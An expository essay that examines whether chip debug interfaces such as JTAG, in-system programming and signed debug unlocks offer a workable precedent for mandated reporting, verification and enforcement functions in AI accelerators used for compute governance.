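# Chip debug interfaces as a precedent for mandated monitoring in AI accelerators

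## Debug ports, AI chips and the question of precedent

A debug interface is a connection built into a chip that lets an outside tool inspect or control the chip's internal state. Engineers use it to find faults in new designs, test chips as they leave the factory and diagnose units that customers return. The most common kind is JTAG, named after the Joint Test Action Group, which devised it, and standardized as IEEE 1149.1. A related facility, in-system programming, lets a manufacturer write a chip's program or configuration after mounting the chip on its circuit board. Most commercial processors have some privileged access of this kind, and makers usually lock it because it reaches beneath the software that users see. On a secured AMD Versal chip, for example, the JTAG port opens fully only after receiving a message with a valid cryptographic signature, according to AMD's *Authenticated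 JTAG* (2026). The chip can ignore an invalid message or lock down in response.

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would give outsiders another kind of access, by requiring the chips that train and run AI models to report or prove facts about themselves, such as where they are or how much computing they have done. One such measure, the Chip Security Act, was among three chip-security bills under consideration for the US defence authorisation act in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Debug ports may be evidence that such functions are practical. The industry has built lockable outside access into its products for decades, so a mandate might require little that is new. But debug practice is a tested design for mandated reporting only to the extent that the two are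 alike.

### Why governments look to chips

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplications and additions that the chip can carry out in parallel. Many accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images and researchers began using for AI training around 2010 to 2012. The proposals mostly concern the expensive accelerators in data centres. These made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023 (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*), so a rule confined to them would leave nearly all electronics unaffected.

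*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the standard case for governing computing power, or "compute". AI development also needs data and algorithms, but these are easy to copy and therefore hard for governments to restrict. Compute differs in four ways. It is detectable, since training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, since anyone can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated, since TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML produces. Sastry and colleagues argue that a government could use these properties to see what developers are doing, steer computing power towards some uses and enforce rules.

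The case has weakened somewhat since then. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Training may also become easier to spread across many sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes methods that could in theory train large models over links of less than 100 megabits per second, whereas modern data centres use more than 400 gigabits per second. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that developers also gain capability by running a finished model for longer, which rules about training don't cover. A chip-level function could still be useful, but a mechanism that takes many years to design and deploy could arrive after the conditions that justified it have changed.

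Sastry and colleagues also warn that badly designed controls could expose private or commercially sensitive information and concentrate power in the hands of whoever operates them. Outside access in general carries these risks, including access through a debug port.

### Reporting, verification and enforcement

Chip functions of the proposed kind are usually called hardware-enabled mechanisms. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the term for mechanisms built into data-centre AI hardware to serve security and governance objectives. These objectives place quite different demands on the hardware.

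Reporting means the chip produces a figure or record for an outsider to read. A regulator might want to know, for example, how much computation went into training a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. At present the developer supplies that figure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical means of checking such figures. A chip that counted its own operations would supply one input to such a check.

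Verification requires more, because the evidence has to convince a party that does not trust the chip's owner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says a verifier has to establish both that the owner described the declared uses of computing power accurately and that there were no undeclared uses. A function inside a chip helps mainly with checking declared uses and accounting for the use of known data centres. It gives no evidence about an undisclosed warehouse of chips that never connect to the verifier.

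With enforcement the chip's operation itself depends on compliance. It might slow down or stop when a licence runs out, for example.

The individual proposals span these categories. A location check times a chip's reply to a signal to establish how far away the chip could be, and it need not use any information about what the chip is computing. Counting computation requires a reliable meter. Proving what a developer ran, such as a particular safety evaluation or a training run on declared data, requires a mechanism with access to code and data. Disabling a chip requires control over its operation. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits across the chip, each checking for a current authorisation. Ansari rates software-based location checks as near-term engineering and on-chip metering as still in need of research. A precedent that is good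 enough for a location check could therefore be far too weak for a meter or an off-switch.

### Keys, signatures and attestation

Debug locks and governance proposals draw on the same small stock of techniques, which is one reason the comparison is attractive.

Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip's own control processors. A fuse is a bit in the chip that a maker can set once and, by design, never reset. Makers use fuses to store keys and to record permanent decisions, such as closing a debug port. A hash function condenses a file of any length into a short string called a hash, or message digest. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash.

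Digital signatures build on hashes. In the scheme that NIST, the US standards institute, specifies for federal use, each signatory has a private key that must stay secret and a corresponding public key that anyone may know. The signatory computes a file's hash and uses the private key to turn it into a signature, which nobody without that key can produce. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the file. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.

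A chip can both check digital signatures and produce them. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how a device with "secure boot" runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. Debug authentication, which checks that a person or tool is authorised before opening a debug interface, can work in the same way, as it does on AMD's Versal. A chip can also sign a report that proves its identity and state to someone elsewhere, which is called attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the internet standards body IETF, names three roles in this process. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. Under an export rule, the attester might be an accelerator in Malaysia, the verifier a server run by the chip's maker, and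 the relying party an official in Washington.

Each of these checks depends on a component that nothing else checks, called the root of trust. It holds the chip's secret keys, and NIST's *Roots of Trust* describes such components as highly reliable and "inherently trusted". But an attacker who extracts the private key from the root of trust can sign false reports that pass every test.

Even if the signing key is safe, a signed report can be false. If a chip reports 10²⁴ operations, the recipient can use the signature to confirm which chip sent the number and that it arrived unaltered, but not that the counter included every operation.

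### Who has made the argument

No published proposal for governing AI chips appears to argue explicitly from the precedent of JTAG or any other debug port. The closest arguments draw on existing security features. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) argues that much of the functionality needed for governance is already widely used, citing the iPhone's block on unauthorised applications, Google's remote checks on chips in its own data centres, and the Trusted Platform Module, a security component that some video games use to combat cheating. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, similarly argues that location checks need not create a backdoor, because disclosed software under the owner's control could send them through existing authenticated channels for managing fleets of chips.

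Ansari examines the component most like a debug port and draws the opposite lesson. AI chips already contain performance counters, hardware registers that count events such as instructions executed or bytes moved, and adapting them would be the cheapest way to build a meter. Ansari judges this the weakest option against a determined opponent, because firmware interfaces can reach the counters and engineers designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. One author's assessment of one component doesn't settle the matter, but it is a reason to treat the debug precedent as a hypothesis and to ask in what ways a debug port and a mandated function would have to be alike for experience with one to count as evidence about the other.

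### Six tests of the precedent

An engineer who connects a debug tool normally has the consent of whoever owns or is building the device. Nvidia's statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* accepts diagnostics and performance monitoring "with the user's knowledge and consent" but rejects hard-wired controls that the user cannot override. A mandate could meet the knowledge requirement through clear disclosure, but consent is harder to claim when a law puts the same function in every chip a buyer might choose.

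Debug access and monitoring also differ in how long they last. Someone debugging a chip connects occasionally, looks and disconnects. A meter for a training run has to work for months on thousands of chips, and a location check has to recur because chips move. Constant operation makes small costs matter. Petrie and Aarne, who propose a monitoring processor beside each accelerator, roughly guess that a 1 to 2% rise in cost would be a significant burden in ordinary circumstances, and that the threshold would be about 5% if regulations required the device. They also want false alarms to be rare. A misreading that a technician could ignore on a test bench might stop a job or start an investigation in a working data centre.

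The output must also be verifiable from a distance. A person debugging a chip believes the reading because the chip, the cable and the tool are all on the same desk, but a distant regulator receives only the message. Debug access alone gives the regulator no way to verify that message, so the proof would have to come from attestation and from a meter that the owner cannot bypass undetected.

The chip's maker, or a customer building a product around the chip, commonly holds the keys to a debug lock, and both want the device to work properly. A regulator, a foreign government, or several parties jointly might hold the keys to a governance function. Petrie and Aarne propose letting the rules on a chip change only when enough of a set of pre-specified stakeholders approve. This would divide power among the stakeholders, but one company usually makes the decisions in ordinary debug practice, so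 that practice offers little experience of running such a scheme.

A maker that worries about its debug port can permanently disable it before the product ships. If an owner could do the same to a mandated monitor, an enforcement scheme would fail, because it relies on the chip itself to prevent forbidden use. A verification scheme might still work if disabling the monitor had consequences. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume that a party that refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

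The sixth test is whom the lock must keep out, and it matters more than the other five. A debug lock usually protects an owner or a maker against outsiders. MITRE, the American non-profit that catalogues security weaknesses in hardware and software, warns that an unprotected JTAG port can let an intruder read and change memory or run unauthorised code. It advises makers to disable the port or require authentication. The device's owner, like its maker, wants intruders kept out and so has good reason to keep the lock working.

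The owner of a chip may be the one trying to defeat a governance mechanism on it. CNAS's 2024 report defines an "adversary" as anyone trying to get round an on-chip mechanism, and explicitly includes companies evading regulation. The later CNAS working paper describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. The buyer held the chips legally at first, with as much time and privacy as it wanted. Sastry and colleagues observe that whoever possesses a chip controls its network connection and power supply. This control makes compute excludable, and so attractive to regulators, but it helps them only until the chip is sold.

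Both CNAS papers concede that commercial versions of these security features are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. How much stronger they must be depends on the setting. A tamper-evident design leaves marks that an inspector can find later, which may deter an owner who wants to cheat secretly and keep a good reputation, but it does little against one who no longer cares about being caught. For that case, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker can reach the keys. O'Gara and colleagues think the attackers to plan for may include states.

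Makers of phones and games consoles, however, lock their products partly against their own customers, some of whom want to run unapproved software, so those locks are a closer comparison than a lock on an industrial controller. Even so, a debug lock's failures are stronger evidence than its successes. A lock that has kept out thieves and hobbyists for years may never have faced an owner with a laboratory and a large sum at stake, so its record gives limited reassurance. But if someone with an ordinary workbench and a single stolen device has broken a lock, the owner very probably could too.

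## How debug ports and in-system programming reach inside a chip

Engineers devised the JTAG port to find bad solder joints. Processor makers later used the same pins to stop a chip, read its memory and alter its program. Makers of programmable chips used them to load whole designs. An unlocked port can therefore give an outsider far more control over a chip than a reporting rule would require. But the port is slow, which limits what anyone could observe through it.

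### Why chips acquired a test port

From the mid-1970s, factories tested finished circuit boards with a "bed of nails", a fixture of metal probes that pressed against contact points on the board. The tester looked for broken connections and short circuits with the power off, and checked chips one at a time with the power on by sending signals to each and measuring the response. The method needed room for a probe at each connection. According to *IEEE 1149.1 JTAG and Boundary Scan Tutorial* (Bennetts, Ley and Bales, 2022), that room disappeared as manufacturers began mounting chips on both sides of the board, placing pins closer together and adding internal layers of wiring. *A Look at Boundary Scan From a Designer's Perspective* (1994) reports that probes could not reach the connections in some newer kinds of packaging.

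Test engineers from several European electronics companies formed the Joint European Test Action Group in 1985. North American members joined in 1986, and the group dropped "European" from its name. IEEE (2001) records that the group offered its final proposal for standardisation in 1988 and that the first version of IEEE 1149.1 was approved in February 1990.

The group's solution, boundary scan, in effect moved the probes inside the chip. The designer places a small memory cell beside each signal pin. In normal operation, signals pass straight through the cell. In test mode, the cell can record the value at its pin or drive a chosen value onto the pin. The cells are linked in a shift register, a row of one-bit stores where every bit moves one place along with each clock tick, so one input and one output are enough to load or read all the cells.

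To check the wiring between two chips, a tester loads values into the output cells of the first chip and reads what arrives at the input cells of the second. It gives each wire a different binary code and sends the codes one bit per test. If two wires touch, at least one test will put opposite values on them, and the tester will see the conflict. No code can be all 0s or all 1s, because a wire stuck at that value would pass. *N* wires therefore need ⌈log₂(*N* + 2)⌉ tests. Four wires need three tests, and 1,000 wires need ten. In an example from Bennetts and colleagues, the tester sends 101 on one wire and 011 on another, and both arrive as 001 because the wires are touching and a 0 on either pulls both down.

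IEEE standards are voluntary, and manufacturers adopted this one because it saved them money. By 1994, 24 vendors offered more than 120 standard components with boundary scan, and *A Look at Boundary Scan From a Designer's Perspective* cites one user who cut the time to separate assembly faults from design faults in a prototype from six weeks to two days. That is a single testimonial, but it shows why buyers wanted the port. A monitoring function that served only a regulator would not save buyers that time, so JTAG's rapid spread is weak evidence that the industry would readily accept one.

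### How the port works

The standard calls the port a test access port and requires four connections. Test Clock times the port's operations, and Test Mode Select controls which operation comes next. Test Data In and Test Data Out carry bits into and out of the chip. An optional fifth connection resets the test circuitry.

A small controller inside the chip interprets these signals. It is a state machine, a circuit that is always in one of a fixed number of states (16 here) and moves between them by fixed rules. At each clock tick it reads Test Mode Select, and the value, 0 or 1, determines the next state. Most of the states belong to two matching branches, one for instructions and one for data. The main steps in each branch are the same:

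- **Capture** copies a value from the chip into a register.
- **Shift** moves the register's contents towards the output, one bit per tick, while new bits enter behind them.
- **Update** puts the newly arrived bits into effect.

The instruction register determines which data register lies between the input and the output. One instruction selects the boundary-scan cells, for example, and another selects a one-bit bypass register that lets data pass through the chip with almost no delay.

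New bits enter the port as old ones leave, so it has no general read-only setting. A tool's ability to change anything depends on the register it has selected. IEEE requires the register that holds a chip's identity code to have no path by which incoming bits could affect the chip, so a tool can read the code but can't alter it. The designer of a mandated meter could likewise build a register that outputs a number and accepts no commands.

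The precedent is weaker on disclosure. Manufacturers may add their own instructions to the port. They must fully document the public ones but can keep others private, and for those IEEE requires only a warning about codes that would make the chip operate hazardously. A published description may therefore cover only part of what a port can do. That is enough for an engineer testing a board, but not for a buyer who wants to confirm that a mandated function does no more than the law allows.

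Board designers often connect several chips in a chain, wiring the data output of each to the data input of the next. All the chips share the clock and mode signals, so their controllers move through the same states at the same time, although each chip can hold a different instruction. To test the wiring between the second and third chips in a chain of three, an engineer loads the wiring test into those two and the bypass instruction into the first, which then adds only one bit to the data path.

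### Reading an identity code

Reading a chip's identity code is one of the simplest uses of the port. The code is optional, but a chip that has one stores it as 32 fixed bits. Bennetts and colleagues give an illustrative code, 00FDEC01 in hexadecimal notation, and a maximum clock rate of 10 MHz, or ten million ticks per second. A tool connected to that chip alone could read the code as follows:

1. The tool holds Test Mode Select at 1 for five ticks. This returns the controller to its reset state from any other state, and a reset automatically selects the identity register.
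2. Over the next four ticks the tool sets Test Mode Select to 0, 1, 0 and 0. The controller passes through its idle state into the data branch and captures the code.
3. During the next 32 ticks the code leaves through Test Data Out, lowest bit first.

The whole reading takes 41 ticks, or 4.1 microseconds. The tool then divides the 32 bits into four fields:

| Bits | Content in the example | Meaning |
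|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Fixed marker showing that an identity code follows |
| 1–11 | 600 (hexadecimal) | Manufacturer, from an industry list |
| 12–27 | 0FDE (hexadecimal) | Part number |
| 28–31 | 0 | Version |

The marker helps a repair engineer working on an unfamiliar board. After a reset, a chip without an identity code puts out a single 0, so the engineer can tell from the first bit whether to read 31 more bits or move on to the next chip in the chain.

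The code identifies a type of chip, and every unit of the same version returns the same 32 bits. That is enough to detect that a factory fitted the wrong part, but not to track a particular accelerator. The 2013 revision of the standard added an optional instruction for reading an identifier for the individual chip.

Even a unique number would prove little to someone checking remotely, because basic JTAG output is unsigned and the standard has no step in which the chip proves that it holds a secret key. Another device wired in the chip's place could return the same number, perhaps by replaying a recording.

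### From test port to debugger

Before chips had built-in debug circuits, an engineer who needed to see what a processor was doing often removed it from the board and plugged in an in-circuit emulator, a larger and more expensive device that behaved like the processor and also exposed its internal signals. Bennetts and colleagues report that such emulators were not viable for processors running faster than about 20 to 30 MHz. Manufacturers instead added debug commands to the processors themselves and usually made these commands available through the test access port. Unlike emulators, which stayed in the laboratory, built-in debug circuits ship in every unit sold, so makers need to lock them.

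The ARM1136, a processor core that chip makers used in products for mobile phones, is a typical example. A debugger halts the processor by sending a command through the port. It can then feed instructions to the processor through one register and exchange data with it through another. To read memory, the debugger makes the processor copy a word from a chosen address into the data register, then shifts the word out. To write to memory, it sends a word in and makes the processor store it. The debugger can also set a breakpoint, an address or event at which the processor halts, and can step through a program by placing a temporary breakpoint at each successive instruction.

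Later Arm designs give the debugger its own route to memory, so it can read or write without using the processor core. On most systems the debugger has this kind of control from the first instruction after a reset, before an operating system or any security software has started. Software that starts later can't be relied on to notice what the debugger did earlier.

Halting a processor can be disruptive or even dangerous. A processor that drives a saw's motor, for instance, may have to keep responding to signals while an engineer looks for a fault. Arm processors therefore also allow a breakpoint to hand control to a small monitor program on the device while other tasks continue. That program takes up some of the processor's time and memory, and Texas Instruments notes that engineers widely prefer JTAG debugging because it uses neither. In a large AI training run, the accelerators exchange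 results frequently, so halting one would soon leave many others waiting.

### Watching without stopping

A trace circuit records a processor's activity without halting it or slowing it down. Program trace keeps the record small by noting only the points where the program branches or responds to an interruption. Software outside the chip then reconstructs the full path from those points and a copy of the program. Data trace records reads from and writes to selected parts of memory. Even when compressed, the output is generally too large for a JTAG port, so it goes to a buffer on the chip or leaves through a separate high-speed connection. Engineers use the JTAG port mainly to set up the trace.

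Trace is the debug function closest to continuous monitoring, but it was designed for engineers who already have the program. It produces a compressed record of branches, and a regulator would need the developer's code to reconstruct from that record what the processor had done. Giving the regulator the code would reveal some of the developer's most valuable secrets.

The Nexus standard, IEEE-ISTO 5001, sorts debug functions into four classes that different processor makers can follow. Class 1 covers halting, stepping and memory access through JTAG. Class 2 adds program trace, class 3 allows access to memory while the processor runs, and class 4 lets a debugger supply substitute memory contents from outside. Class 2 also includes "ownership trace", which shows which task the processor is working on. A verifier of AI workloads would probably want similar information, but the operating system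 supplies the task's label by writing it to a register, so an owner who controlled the operating system could supply a false one.

Another standard, IEEE 1687, deals with the growing number of small test and measurement circuits inside chips, which it calls "instruments". Bennetts and colleagues define the term broadly enough to include circuits for monitoring and configuration. The standard describes how to reach an instrument through the test access port but leaves the instrument's design to the maker. A compute meter could be one of these instruments, so its designer would not have to invent a new way to read it. The designer would still have to make the meter accurate and resistant to tampering.

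### Writing a chip's configuration

Programmable logic devices are chips whose circuits a customer configures after manufacture. Their makers were among the first to adopt JTAG in the early 1990s, because the port let factories load the configuration once the chip was on its board. This in-system programming reduced the need for separate programming stations and removed the need for sockets, which could damage pins. It also let engineers upgrade equipment already in the field.

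At first each maker had its own method, so a factory had to program devices from different makers one by one. A working group formed in 1996 to devise a common method, which became IEEE 1532. The standard provides instructions for entering programming mode, writing a configuration and leaving the mode, with optional instructions for functions such as erasing the device. The factory can read the configuration back to verify that it wrote the data correctly.

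Being able to write a device's configuration gives someone more power than being able to read it. Someone who reads the configuration may learn trade secrets, but the device still works as before. Writing changes what the device does, and if the configuration is stored in permanent memory, the change remains after the cable is unplugged. Write access can also make later readings false. For example, someone could reconfigure a meter to count only every second operation, so that it reported a plausible number that was half the true one. On a processor, someone who can install a program can often read data as well, because the program can copy out any data the processor lets it reach.

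Governance proposals differ in which of these powers they need. A rule requiring a chip to report its operation count would need read access to one or two registers. The updatable rules that Petrie and Aarne propose would need some form of write access, and whoever controlled the updates could change what the chip allowed or reported. In-system programming shows that manufacturers can deliver such changes to chips already in use.

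IEEE's description of the port has broadened as its uses have grown. The 2001 edition of the standard covers testing and "observing or modifying circuit activity". The 2013 edition became inactive in March 2024 (IEEE, 2013). Its planned replacement, IEEE's *Standard for Test Access Port and Boundary-Scan Architecture*, explicitly includes loading data into a chip during programming, configuration or debug.

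### How much the port can carry

A standard JTAG port sends out at most one bit per clock tick. Suppose that an inspector wanted to copy the entire memory of an accelerator with 80 GB, using a 10 MHz clock:

80 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits per byte = 6.4 × 10¹¹ bits

6.4 × 10¹¹ bits ÷ 10⁷ bits per second = 64,000 seconds, or about 18 hours

This is a best case, because it ignores the commands and status bits that a debugger has to send. The ARM1136, for example, adds two status bits to every 32 bits of data. JTAG clocks typically run at between 10 and 100 MHz, and even at 100 MHz the copy would take almost 1.8 hours. Serial Wire Debug, Arm's two-wire alternative to JTAG, can move up to 4 MB per second, so the copy would take about five and a half hours.

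These speeds are all too low for copying an accelerator's memory during training. If the chip kept running, the last part of the copy would come from a much later stage of training than the first, so the copy might not match the memory's contents at any single moment. Halting the chip would give a consistent copy but stop the work for hours. An inspector could fit an adapter to every board and copy many chips in parallel, but a single snapshot would then produce 80 terabytes of data per thousand chips.

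Boundary scan can take much smaller snapshots without disturbing the chip. IEEE gave the port its own clock partly so that test data could move while the chip kept working, and it names on-line system monitoring as a use. But the gaps between snapshots are long for a processor. Emptying a 500-bit register at 5 MHz takes 100 microseconds, during which a processor running at 1 GHz goes through 100,000 cycles. The snapshots also show only the signals at the chip's pins, which would rarely be enough to tell one computation from another.

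Reading a 64-bit count of operations takes only 64 clock ticks, or 6.4 microseconds at 10 MHz, plus a little time for the instruction. A tool could take a reading every second for months and use less than a thousandth of one per cent of the port's capacity. A debug port is therefore too slow to copy out the contents of a training run but fast enough to collect totals from a meter inside the chip.

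Debug ports work well for occasional diagnosis. An engineer investigating a crash usually needs a few registers and a small region of memory. A megabyte takes less than a second to read at 10 MHz, and the processor has often already stopped. Collecting meter readings through the same port would require a standing connection. Whoever held that connection could also halt the chip or rewrite its program, unless the maker could unlock only the meter's register.

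## How chip makers lock and unlock debug access

Chip makers can already unlock only part of a debug port, on a specific chip and at a specific stage of its life. A regulator who wanted access only to a meter would need much the same controls. But even the most advanced debug locks are designed to check who is requesting access, while a regulator would need proof from the chip about itself.

### Five kinds of lock

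Some chips have no lock on their debug port, so anyone who can reach the port can use it, however well the device's software is protected. CWE's *On-Chip Debug and Test Interface With Improper Access Control*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, gives the example of a home router with a strong login. Someone with physical access to the router's open JTAG port could bypass the login, copy the firmware and alter data. Some makers try to compensate for a missing lock by hiding the port's connections in the inner layers of the circuit board, but anyone who reaches them still has full access.

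A disabling bit is a stored setting that turns off debug functions. It keeps out casual users, but it can't check who is changing it, so anyone who can write to it can open the port. A single error or successful attack then exposes everything the port can reach. Designers can link the setting to wider protections. On STMicroelectronics' STM32L5 microcontrollers, for example, the level of read protection determines the debug permissions, according to the company's *Debug support (DBG)*.

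With the simplest password lock, the user sends the same password every time, so anyone who records it can use it again. Arm's *Securing the debug interface of your devices* (2022) calls simple password locks inadequate for modern connected devices. Arm designs processors that other companies build into their chips, so its advice reaches much of the industry. Mistakes can weaken a password lock further. CWE describes a deliberately flawed chip from a 2021 hardware-security contest whose lock accepted a 512-bit secret but used only 32 of the bits, which left about 4.3 billion possibilities. The lock also set no limit on wrong guesses.

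In challenge-response authentication, the chip sends an unpredictable number, and the user signs it with a private key and returns it. The key never crosses the port, and a recorded response can't be reused because the next number will be different. Only the holder of the right private key, or someone that holder has certified, can open the port. If the key leaks, however, anyone who obtains it can open every chip that accepts it.

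A permanent fuse blocks debug access for everyone, including the maker. In the specification for its CoreSight debug system, Arm (2022) says makers can blow a fuse in production parts or wire the debug permission permanently off. They usually also produce a development version of the chip with debugging enabled. A maker that relies on the fuse may have no other lock behind it, so the whole port would reopen if the fuse failed. This ranking assumes that each lock works as designed, which has not been true of some products.

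### Watching, controlling and protected software

Many Arm processors run two classes of software. Ordinary software includes the main operating system and applications, while "secure" software handles keys and other sensitive material. Arm gives a debugger separate permissions for each class, and within each class it separates watching from controlling. Four signals inside the chip carry these permissions:

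| What the debugger may do | Signals that must be on |
|---|---|
| Watch ordinary software | NIDEN or DBGEN |
| Control ordinary software | DBGEN |
| Watch secure software | (SPNIDEN or SPIDEN) and (NIDEN or DBGEN) |
| Control secure software | SPIDEN and DBGEN |

Permission to control software always includes permission to watch it, and permission to control or watch secure software requires the same permission for ordinary software. Chip companies that use Arm's designs adopt the same scheme. For example, Microchip's *Debug* lists the same four signals, which a security module on the chip manages.

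Arm illustrates the difference with a mobile phone. To stop people from making the phone report a false identification number to the network, its maker has to lock the debug functions that control the chip, but can leave open those that only observe it. To protect encryption keys, the maker has to lock both. The first case resembles a governance problem because the phone reports a fact about itself that its owner may have a reason to falsify.

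Arm defines control as any operation that changes the system's defined behaviour. Watching alone can still reveal sensitive information. For example, measuring how long a secure routine takes counts as watching ordinary software, because ordinary software could make the same measurement. An outsider with the lowest level of permission could therefore learn something about protected work from its timing.

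The permissions are also too coarse for a compute meter. On the STM32L5, the signal that lets a debugger read performance counters also enables trace, so a regulator given that permission to read a total could also follow the program's execution.

Newer Arm designs no longer offer permission to watch the most protected software without permission to control it. Arm's system for confidential computing, which hides data and code from a machine's operator while they are in use, adds two classes of software, "realm" for the hidden workloads and "root" for the firmware that oversees the whole system. Each has a permission for control but no separate one for watching. Arm's *DBGAUTHSTATUS, Debug Authentication Status register* shows a similar change for secure software, where on newer processors the watching permission takes the same value as the control permission. A regulator who wanted to observe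 a confidential workload through these permissions would also have to receive the power to change it, so a mandated meter would need a separate, narrower route.

### How a signed unlock works

Arm's *Authenticated Debug Access Control* (2022) sets out a common method for challenge and response. It involves the chip and a computer that an engineer has connected to it:

1. The computer may first ask for the chip's model, serial number and life-cycle state. This step is optional and requires no authorisation.
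2. The computer asks to begin, and the chip replies with a challenge of 256 bits.
3. The computer sends a chain of certificates. Each is a signed statement that the holder of a certain key may request certain permissions. The first normally contains the maker's root public key, which the chip checks against a record in its permanent memory. Each certificate then vouches for the next. Two or three are usual.
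4. The computer sends a debug token, which lists the permissions it wants. The signature on the token also covers the challenge, and the computer can produce it only with the private key that matches the last certificate.
5. The chip checks the signatures, confirms that the certificates apply to it and works out which permissions to grant.

A certificate can limit its holder to one product family, one individual chip or one life-cycle state. It can also limit debugging to named sections of the software. If two certificates in a chain name different chips, the request fails.

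The permissions are a row of 128 bits, where 1 means allowed and 0 means refused. Arm computes the result as

granted = (*R* AND *C* AND *M*) OR (*F* AND NOT *M*)

*R* is the request and *C* contains the permissions that every certificate in the chain allows. *M* marks the bits that the maker has left adjustable, and *F* gives the fixed values of the rest. Arm lets each chip's designer decide what the bits mean. Suppose that a designer used four of them for the permissions described above, and that a technician asked for everything:

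| | Control secure | Watch secure | Control ordinary | Watch ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician requests (*R*) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Root certificate allows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Technician's certificate allows | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Maker left adjustable (*M*) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Maker's fixed value (*F*) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chip grants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The technician's certificate rules out access to secure software, and the maker has permanently switched off control of ordinary software on this chip, so no certificate could restore it. The technician can only watch ordinary software.

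Arm recommends that a chip in normal use lock itself again after a full power cycle. The chip then issues a new challenge, so the next unlock requires a new signature. Silicon Labs, an American chip maker, uses a more convenient system, in which the same signed token works after every restart. According to Silicon Labs' *Debug Unlock*, the token can open selected functions without erasing the chip's memory. It works until the company that owns the product makes the chip change its challenge, so an outside engineer with the token keeps access if the company forgets to do this.

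Time limits are harder to enforce. The fixed part of an Arm certificate has no expiry date, although Arm's *New SDC-600 for Secure Authenticated Debug* says one of the company's debug products supports certificates that expire. To enforce an expiry date, a chip needs a clock that the user can't set back. An AI accelerator with a time-limited licence would need one too.

In its specification, Arm assumes that the chip and the engineer's computer are trustworthy and that the attacker is on the connection between them. Arm leaves the security of the chip itself, including the circuits that enforce the permissions, to the chip's designer. This is reasonable for a protocol, but a chip could follow the specification perfectly and still have protections that are easy for its owner to defeat.

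### From the factory to the repair bench

The factory needs full debug access to test a chip, the customer normally needs none, and an engineer investigating a failure may need full access again. Life-cycle states let the maker set the locks in advance for each stage of the chip's life.

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip, and its published documents show how these states work in detail. Manufacturers have received a version of it for production: OpenTitan's *Life Cycle Controller Technical Specification* records that the controller has been "taped out", meaning that the finished design went to a factory. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes the main states:

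| State | Purpose | Can it run software? | Debug access |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAW | Blank chip | No | Closed |
| TEST_UNLOCKED | Factory testing | Yes | Fully open |
| TEST_LOCKED | Protection in transit | No | Closed |
| DEV | Software development | Yes | Processor debugging open, factory test circuits closed |
| PROD | Normal use | Yes | Closed |
| PROD_END | Normal use, with no later reopening | Yes | Closed |
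| RMA | Fault analysis after return | Yes | Fully open |
| SCRAP | End of life | No | Closed, except for reading the state |

The chip records its state in one-time programmable memory, so it can't return to an earlier state. It can alternate between TEST_LOCKED and TEST_UNLOCKED only because the design provides several numbered copies of each state. If the pattern in memory doesn't match a valid state, the controller disables every function. Damage to a few bits is therefore more likely to disable the chip than to unlock it, which is an advantage over using a single bit to disable debug access.

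RMA stands for "return material authorization", the industry's term for sending back a faulty product. OpenTitan distinguishes the chip's creator, which made it, from its owner, whose signed software runs on it. To reopen debug access on a chip in normal use, the creator must supply a secret code unique to that chip. The hardware erases all the owner's software and data from flash memory and verifies the erasure before it moves the chip to the RMA state and opens debug access.

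The owner's encryption keys need further protection, because a copy of the encrypted data may exist elsewhere. OpenTitan's hardware derives the chip's keys partly from its life-cycle state. A chip in the RMA state produces different keys from the ones it produced in normal use, and since it can never return to normal use, nobody can recreate the old keys on it. The designers wanted to stop the creator, who legitimately holds the unlock code, from reopening a chip and impersonating its owner. A regulator with a similar code would present the same risk, and this protection would work against a regulator too.

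OpenTitan offers no temporary unlock during normal use. Its designers concluded that a safe version would have to limit its duration and the number of restarts, and require a fresh challenge. Even then, an outsider could take over the device without the processor detecting it, which they judged too dangerous for a production chip.

Another open design, Caliptra, works the opposite way. It is a root of trust that companies can build into larger chips. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes a signed unlock for chips in normal use, with up to eight levels that have different privileges and their own public keys. In principle, a maker could reserve one level for a regulator, but only at the factory, because the maker records the keys during manufacturing and then locks that part of the memory. A later law could not add a level to a chip already sold. The levels also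 work separately, so they don't provide the joint approval by several stakeholders that Petrie and Aarne propose.

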